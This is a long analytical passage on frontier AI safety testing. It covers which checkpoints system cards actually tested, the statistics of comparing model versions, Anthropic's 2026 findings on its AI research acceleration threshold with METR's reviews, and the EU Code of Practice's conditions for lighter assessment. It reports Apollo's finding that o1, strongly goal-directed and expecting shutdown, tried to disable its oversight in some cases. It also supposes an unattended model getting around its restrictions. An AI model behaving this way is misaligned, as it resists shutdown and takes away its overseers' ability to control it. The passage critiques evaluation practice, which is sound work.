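| Professional | 16% | 13% |

OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. It then improved the lower-scoring model's instruction following before release, but kept the earlier low scores as evidence.

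The conclusion was probably still right. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low for hacking despite its higher scores, and the framework at the time allowed the release of models rated Medium. The hacking rating would have blocked the release of o1 only if the released version were two levels more dangerous than the tests indicated. The margin was smaller in biology and chemistry, where OpenAI had already rated o1 Medium.

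METR and the government institutes ran into similar faults. With simple agent software, the checkpoint METR tested did worse than a public model. After METR adapted the software, the checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used its tools incorrectly. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 70% of its 60 failures are spurious. If better formatting turned a quarter of those 42 failures into successes, the score would rise to about 50 with no change in the model's knowledge of the subject.

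When testing a version of o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI testing institutes, adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. They described the version they tested inconsistently, as an early version in one place and as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024" in another.

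Apollo's results raise a different difficulty because they cover o1's behavior as well as its capabilities. When Apollo strongly pushed the model to pursue a goal and led it to expect a shutdown, the model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of cases. A little more safety training could change such a rate considerably while barely changing the model's scores in science or programming.

The vague wording on release day led Mowshowitz to make two wrong assumptions in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, which he wrote before OpenAI added the list of checkpoints. He assumed that METR had tested the finished model and that OpenAI had run its refusal tests on an older one. He had asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive reply by the time he published.

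Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon confirmed that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well than the release and said he wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better. He added that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. A weaker checkpoint can show that a model can do at least a certain amount, but certifying that the model is not dangerous requires knowing the most it can do. A weaker checkpoint is therefore a worse choice for the purpose Roon described.

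### How precisely later system cards identify the version

OpenAI identified the tested versions more clearly for its next reasoning model, o3-mini. In the January 2025 system card, it named a near-final checkpoint and the launched one. It stated that outside experts' testing and two persuasion studies with human participants had used the near-final checkpoint, and that every other result came from the launched model. These few sentences let a reader match almost every result to a version.

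A month later, OpenAI warned in general terms that the production version of GPT-4.5 might produce slightly different results from the published ones. METR had received an earlier checkpoint a week before release, according to its newsletter. OpenAI had run its own automated Preparedness tests on the launched model as well as during training, so its results were a better guide to the released model than METR's.

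OpenAI offered customers a "pro" setting for GPT-5 that applies extra computation in parallel to each question, but it did not rerun its safety tests at that setting. It relied on results for the ordinary reasoning version, which it considered "strong proxies". Both settings use the same underlying model, but extra computation can raise scores. The missing tests mattered less in biology, where OpenAI was already treating the model as High.

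In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology, while a few trusted partners get Claude Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted. Anthropic reports its capability assessment for Mythos 5, the right version for measuring dangerous abilities.

A reader who knows which safeguards were in place still may not know when in training the testers received the model. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "iterative model evaluations". InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documents, reports that the company tests snapshots throughout training and also considers the final release version. METR tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Mythos Preview, according to *METR*, an online summary of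 the April card. That phrase could describe a version from a day or a month before release.

OpenAI used a similarly incomplete label in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, which reported that the security company Gray Swan had tested Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material (OpenAI). For at least two of its own tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, OpenAI stated that it built the test after Astra had finished training, so those tests could not have been run on a mid-training checkpoint.

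| Disclosure | How it identifies the tested version | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| o1, on release day | "Near-final" or "earlier" | What had changed since |
| o1, two weeks later | Two named checkpoints | How outside testers' snapshots differed |
| o3-mini | Two named checkpoints, with exceptions listed | Very little |
| Claude Mythos Preview, METR's test | "Pre-release snapshot" | How close it was to release |
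| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's test | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | The point in training |

Developers can also test a better version than the one they release. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's benchmark scores by using an internal version of the model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Developers have a commercial incentive to test their strongest version for advertising, but in a safety test, a weak version makes the model look less dangerous.

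### What "nearly identical" would have to mean

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune in 2026 that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, supporting software and run. If so, a small difference in scores between two versions may not be meaningful. But a small test can fail to detect a difference that matters.

Suppose an earlier checkpoint solves 40 of 100 tasks and the released version solves 46. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance) is:

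√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about −8 to +20 points. The released version could be anywhere from slightly worse than the checkpoint to far better. A developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference, but this would be very weak evidence that the two versions are nearly identical.

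If both versions attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task. Many tasks are so easy that both versions solve them or so hard that both fail, and these add no noise to the comparison. Suppose both versions solve 36 tasks, only the checkpoint solves 4, only the release solves 10, and neither solves the other 50. The difference is still 6 points, but the standard error falls to about 3.7 and the interval narrows to between −1 and +13. Comparing task by task helps much less if the versions succeed on different tasks. With 20 tasks that only the checkpoint solves and 26 that only the release solves, the interval is −7 to +19, almost as wide as before.

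Real tests are often smaller than this. The US institute tested o1 on 40 hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes' method gives o1's score a standard error of about 8 points. The institutes said their error bars, calculated the same way, do not include the effect of changing the agent software. A test of this size could easily miss a 6-point gain between an early version and the release.

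Even a precise average score can miss an increase in dangerous capability. The released version could score five points lower than the tested version on easy questions and five points higher on the hardest steps of an attack, leaving the overall score unchanged.

### When an earlier result can carry over

Testing early versions is still useful because it gives the developer time to act on the results. OpenAI, for example, warned about Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before releasing it. Testing several checkpoints also shows a trend. If three successive versions score 25%, 32% and 39%, staff can expect the next to score in the mid-40s and can start preparing safeguards. A single test of the final model would give them only the last score. OpenAI said that it tested o1 throughout training and again before launch. Outside experts had access to successive snapshots from October to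 early December.

A developer should be able to rely on an earlier result, provided it first states what has changed since the test, including any further training and any changes to tools, computation limits and safeguards. OpenAI's short description of the changes to o1 was useful because it indicated a need to repeat the tests that the near-final checkpoint had failed through poor instruction following.

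The developer should then rerun some of the tests on the release version. Automated hacking challenges are easy to repeat, and rerunning them on o1 would have answered the question about its low scores. Staff should choose the tasks before they see how the new version performs, and include some that the earlier version narrowly failed, since an improvement is most likely to show up there. Expert questioning is too slow to repeat in full after every change, but an expert could retry the few points where the earlier model failed.

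The developer needs to decide in advance how large a gain over the earlier version it will accept, and this should depend on how far that version was from the capability threshold. For example, if a score of 60% would suggest dangerous ability and the earlier version scored 40%, the developer might allow a gain of 10 points. The earlier result would then apply to the released version only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lay below 10 points.

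The paired example above fails this rule because its interval reaches 13. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from 2.4 to 9.6, and the result would carry over even though the release is measurably better. This rule requires a developer with too few tasks to collect more evidence or repeat the full assessment, whereas a developer would benefit from a small test if the only criterion were whether the difference is statistically significant. Google faces a similar decision when it updates a released model, but its framework sets no numerical margin.

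Outside testers would benefit from the same information. In 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR, which wrote the checklist, more confident in its own results (METR, 2025). Chen wants companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a benchmark score. Reporting changes to safety tests would help too, though a list of changes alone cannot show how much those changes affected the results.

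### Tests on versions trained to be dangerous

Some safety tests require a version that deliberately differs from the release, such as a fine-tuned copy. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned copies only of its older models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for setting "such a high bar" by committing to this testing, but said that if it was not following through, "the public deserves to know". He warned that without such tests OpenAI might underestimate the worst risks, such as a model helping someone make a virus more transmissible.

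Removing a model's refusals is a weaker test than fine-tuning it for harm, because it reveals only capabilities the model already has. Both methods give testers an advantage over ordinary users, so a low score is more reassuring.

OpenAI had already used "pre-mitigation" versions of o1, which had not received the public model's safety training, for several biology tests. It also listed "custom model training" among the methods it used "where relevant", but it is unclear from that phrase whether OpenAI trained o1 on dangerous material.

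OpenAI has since fine-tuned at least one newer model in this way. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b for download, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy did not reach High. The test was especially important because people who download a model can retrain it themselves. But gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's most capable model, so the result did not show how much fine-tuning could add to the one that was.

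In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, so METR did not have to infer the released model's abilities from an earlier checkpoint, as it had with o1 and GPT-4.5. The name "railfree" suggests that OpenAI had removed safeguards, which would not amount to retraining the model for harm. OpenAI also required its communications and legal teams to approve METR's account before publication.

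## Anthropic's 2026 finding that its models had not reached the AI research threshold

Anthropic found twice in 2026 that its models had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders can rarely trace how a developer got from the evidence to a declaration that its model is not near a threshold, but they can see more than usual in this case. The record includes two Risk Reports, two rounds of review by METR, two revisions of the threshold, and a stock market filing in which Anthropic reversed the finding.

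### What the threshold measures

The threshold applies to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large team of top researchers. In principle it covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

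Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

For the second condition, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. The policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computation it uses for training and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9x. Two such years multiply to 81x, so the company has doubled its rate of progress when it gains 81x in a single year. In general:

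rate compared with baseline = log(gain this year) / log(gain in a normal year)

A gain of 27x would be 1.5 times the baseline rate, because log 27 / log 9 = 1.5.

Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. If they write twice as much code but wait just as long for chips to run experiments, progress may speed up much less. This matters because some of the evidence concerned how much work Anthropic's staff were getting done.

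### February: a survey of 16 staff

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "far from" being able to fully automate AI research, and rated the risk very low. The report devoted about five pages to this risk, compared with about 45 for sabotage by AI models.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the range on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the tests could no longer show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. None of them believed that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software, according to the model's system card.

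People who work with a model every day know about failures that no benchmark measures, so their opinion is useful, but 16 people is a small sample. If one in six of all the staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. The question was also about replacing a person. A model that couldn't replace anyone might still make the whole team much faster, which the threshold's second condition covers.

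### METR's review in May

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report and published its conclusions in May. It had seen nonpublic evidence, which it lists as Anthropic's internal research tests, Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey. METR notes that Anthropic had shared some of this material during earlier work together.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

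METR made fairly basic criticisms of the survey: Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answer options that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. METR's own earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which may not have changed the result but is an embarrassing mistake when the main evidence comes from 16 people.

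METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's overall argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, along with evidence that would give earlier warning of acceleration.

METR published an original review, which covered the report as METR had received it, and an updated one, which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR told readers to refer to the original. METR was right to publish the original, because readers who saw only the updated version might never have learned what Anthropic had to correct. Even in the updated review, METR found the support for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate.

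By the time the review came out, Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

### Two revisions of the definition

Anthropic changed the threshold's wording twice between the two Risk Reports. It described the first set of changes, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some of the edits to this threshold were substantive. The second set came in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and made the acceleration condition harder to meet:

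| | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress must be twice as fast as | the rate expected without significant help from AI | that rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration | "could" follow | "seems likely" to follow |

"Sustained" here means over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic made the July change because of a case that the April wording handled badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company used to gain 9x a year. The easy ideas have run out, so it would now gain only 3x without AI, but with AI it still gains 9x. Under the April wording, it is progressing twice as fast as it would without AI, since 9x equals two successive 3x gains, and the threshold could be met. Under the July wording, the threshold would not be met, because the company is moving no faster than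 before. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the point when AI starts improving itself at an accelerating rate.

The reasoning is sound, but the new comparison also requires Anthropic to judge how much AI contributed to past progress, and that judgment affects how fast progress must be to meet the threshold. If the fastest sustained progress without AI was 9x a year, the company needs 81x (9 × 9). If it then has three strong generations at a pace of 27x a year and decides that AI did not contribute significantly to them, the required pace rises to 729x (27 × 27).

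The timing also invites suspicion, since the stricter wording took effect a week before the cutoff date of the next Risk Report on Anthropic's models. In his commentary on that report, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He was concerned about the habit of working around thresholds. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to rewrite or otherwise ignore it. He also expects developers to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he wants much stronger justification for changes made when a decision is pending, even if keeping the old rule then has real drawbacks.

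### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published the second Risk Report on 14 August. The company again found that its models had not reached the threshold, but now rated the risk from automated research as low instead of very low, and expressed less confidence in the rating.

The evidence that Claude could not replace Anthropic's researchers was fairly strong. CoBench, Anthropic's internal engineering test, asked models to find the root cause of problems that Mythos Preview could not handle reliably. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8%. Both were well short of the 85% mark for replacing research staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that CoBench was useful because Anthropic's best older tests were no longer informative.

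The second condition was much closer to being met. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production software. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. One of its measures was the AECI, the general capability index it had also used to compare Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5. Its Opus models were still on the earlier trend line, and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic did not believe that AI had caused the jump.

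According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. It also believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it could plausibly have exceeded a factor of two overall. METR later calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

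The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, but readers could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative.

Some public evidence also suggested a large effect. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if he was right, he was estimating productivity, which Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes from the rate of progress.

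Anthropic described the threshold in the August report as a potential early warning. It most feared that AI research would compound until effective compute grew by a factor of between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year, far more than the 81x in the policy's example. Reaching the threshold would therefore not show that a catastrophe was close. But if the threshold is meant as an early warning, it makes little sense to hide how close the company is to reaching it.

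### Why no outside review was required

No outside organisation appears to have published a review of the AI research finding before the August report. The policy did not require one, because Anthropic had concluded that no model had crossed the threshold. A negative finding therefore removes the requirement for outside review of that finding, which is a serious weakness when the judgement is close.

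The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review anyway but had not, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time. Anthropic says it usually seeks feedback from trusted outsiders while drafting, so some may have commented privately.

METR's staff began working at Anthropic on 12 August, two days before Anthropic published its report, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its review on 5 November, 83 days after the report. The policy's mandatory procedure would have required Anthropic to send the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and to ask for public comments within 30 days.

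### METR's estimate in November

METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR as it prepared to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic let it use its models without charge. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

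METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The individual estimates varied a lot:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
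| The same scores, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic may not be speeding up as much on messier work.

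METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

A doubling of the overall pace does not automatically meet Anthropic's definition. As a rough illustration, if METR's central figures are taken literally and the earlier pace is set at 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. Anthropic would therefore be progressing twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI (2 divided by 1.2). If AI caused the whole increase, both ratios would be 2.

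Experts who accepted much the same evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, comparing the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. METR's own *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

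When the evidence is this evenly balanced, the result depends on the company's default. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless there was a good enough case that it had not. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. A private estimate just below two, with a plausible chance that the true value was higher, would have had difficulty passing the old test but was enough for a negative finding under the new one. Anthropic still takes the more cautious approach for known chemical and biological weapons.

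### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publications. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

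This reason is credible because a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could help competitors do the same, and the danger in question is that AI progress becomes too fast. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and readers can't judge whether each one was necessary.

METR reduced the problem by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore have let more people join the argument without settling it.

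### The November determination

Anthropic announced its change of position in the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner compared successive versions of one paragraph, and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared in between:

| Date | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | In the past it had failed to identify one until afterwards; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
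| 9 November | It did not consider that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The 10 November version also removed the statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The last two entries in the table are compatible, because the system card was about one model and the determination was about where Anthropic's research was heading. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy reasonably allows this. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will respond late.

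An expectation is harder for outsiders to check, though. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The forecasts, which are the evidence a reader would most want to see, are redacted.

Meeting the threshold calls for stronger measures but does not oblige Anthropic to stop. These measures include ambitious security research, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, and logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the logs for threats. Anthropic had also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, at least for its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

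The remaining measures were less advanced. Mowshowitz had judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing the full set, and noted that its protections against model theft still didn't cover attacks by nation states. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. On 30 November, it announced the six-week delay in training its next model.

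Basing the determination on future models also creates a loophole in the external review rule. That rule, the firmest version of the commitment, applies when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has not said that any particular model has, so the rule may not yet apply. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include externally reviewed Risk Reports, so it may well arrange a review of the next one, which is due by mid-February 2027.

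### Did discretion delay the finding?

Anthropic published a report that its models had not reached the threshold, then announced 88 days later that they had. If METR's estimate is right, the company made about as much progress in those 88 days as it would once have made in six months.

The best evidence that Anthropic could have acted sooner is the word "expect", which had been in the threshold's definition since at least April. Because of that wording, the company did not need to show in August that progress had already doubled. It privately estimated a factor just below two and believed that its models were helping to sustain the faster pace, so it could reasonably have expected a doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that METR's central estimate matched what had "been obviously happening".

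On the other side, Anthropic thought in August that its estimate was probably too high, and most of the researchers closest to the evidence leaned towards agreeing that its models had not reached the threshold in July. The models may not have crossed it until the autumn. An earlier finding that they had crossed it would have started work on stronger protections sooner, but would not have stopped any training or release.

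There is also a good case that the system of reporting and review worked. In May, METR asked for evidence that would reveal acceleration earlier, and in August Anthropic used such evidence. It then gave METR the private report and much more of its data, and let METR publish its conclusion that the public version had understated the acceleration. Anthropic changed its finding five days after METR published.

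METR may not deserve all the credit for that change. On 2 November, three days before METR published but four days after its staff had finished their work at Anthropic, the company warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Anthropic also had a separate reason to be candid that autumn, since a misleading prospectus can expose a company to lawsuits. METR was there only because Anthropic had invited it. If Anthropic had kept the private report to itself, its policy would not have required it to disclose the 1.97.

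On balance, the August finding was defensible, but Anthropic had no good reason to describe it so vaguely. Confidentiality is a poor excuse, because Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 in November when it could have redacted the figure. Anthropic could have published the same figure in August and explained why it thought the true one was probably lower.

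## The European Code of Practice on when lighter assessment is allowed

Anthropic could decide whether to show METR the private version of its August report, but in the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must explain their reasoning to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. It also sets conditions under which a model needs less scrutiny because it is no more dangerous than an earlier one.

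### A voluntary code for binding duties

The duties come from Article 55 of the Act and apply whether or not a developer signs the Code. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and it and the AI Board later confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance by other means. But following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the law.

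The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic calculations). The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

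### When a developer has to test

Throughout a model's life, a signatory runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, the Code's term for screening assessments, at trigger points it chooses. It can tie these points to time, training computation, stages of development, the number of people with access, or the tools and computation available to the model. The Code sets no number comparable to Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, but the signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, and the AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

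In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the process. The developer must complete a full assessment before first putting a model on the EU market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The chapter's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, and better evaluation methods.

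The last example can apply to an unchanged model, a case Google's reassessment rule does not cover. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new assessment, the Code requires it to finish that assessment before releasing the change.

A developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". It also doesn't have to reassess an update if it reasonably concludes that the old justification still holds, unless the six-monthly review of its most capable models is due. The developer makes both judgments itself, and the Code sets no numerical test for either.

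### The reference-model conditions

The Code is more precise about models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk. To serve as a safe reference model for a risk, a model must meet three conditions:

1. Either it was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through a full assessment that found its systemic risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report on it.
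2. The developer has sufficient visibility into characteristics such as its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

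The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant, light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all of its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
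3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, such as measurement error. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as one, the developer has six months to find another or to do everything it skipped.

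A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators before or after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The chapter has no general waiver of internal testing, although it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment without listing them. The developer must still send the AI Office a report.

Some 2026 models would have had trouble meeting the benchmark condition. Gemini 3.6 Flash made large gains in software engineering, so Google could hardly treat it as similarly safe to Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyberattacks unless it argued that software engineering was not relevant. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a closer case, because Anthropic would have to explain why the model's strong RNA results did not matter for biological weapons.

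### Applying the conditions to an invented update

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model called R in January and sends its report to the AI Office. In May, it prepares an update called U. It has trained U further on programming, and customers will be able to leave U working unattended for twelve hours instead of one. The developer runs one benchmark for each risk, scored out of 100, with a margin of error of 2 points on each score:

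| Risk | R | U | Similarly safe or safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 62 | 60 | Probably |
| Cyberattacks | 48 | 57 | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 70 | 71 | Arguable |
| Loss of control | 35 | 34 | Probably not |

R qualifies as a reference model because the developer built it, assessed it in full and reported on it, and nothing has since cast doubt on the result.

The developer next asks whether U could cause harm in a materially different way. Running unattended for twelve hours, U might get around its restrictions and keep working for a long time before anyone checked. That is a new loss-of-control scenario, so U probably fails this condition even though it scores lower than R.

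On cyberattacks, U fails because it scored 9 points higher. Manipulation is harder to decide, since U scored one point higher and the margin of error on the difference between two scores is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The true change could therefore be anywhere from −1.8 to +3.8. The developer could call a one-point gain negligible, but the Code also requires a safety margin, so the developer should be able to explain why a gain of nearly 4 points would not matter either.

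Finally, the developer considers known differences between the models. The programming training is another reason to fail U on cyberattacks. For weapons, the developer has to ask whether twelve hours of unattended work would help someone plan a long laboratory procedure, which a short benchmark might not reveal. If the developer has good reason to think it would not help, U qualifies for weapons.

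The developer therefore needs outside evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for weapons. Because the extra training and longer working time are deliberate and material changes, the developer must also complete a full assessment before releasing U. It can reuse any January results that are still appropriate. If U had been a compressed copy of R with the same tools and no higher scores, it would probably have qualified for all four risks.

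The conditions don't completely prevent gradual drift. They don't clearly stop an updated model from becoming the reference model for the next update once the AI Office has its report. Four updates that each gained 3 points on manipulation would add up to 12, even if each gain looked minor, but the AI Office would have the reports it needed to notice the total increase.

### What the developer must write down

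The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which has to include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the systemic risks, including the safety margins;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
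- if the developer relied on a reference model, an explanation of how both models meet the conditions;
- any available reports from outside evaluators or, if there were none, the reason.

The Code allows a developer to forgo outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe or safer. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

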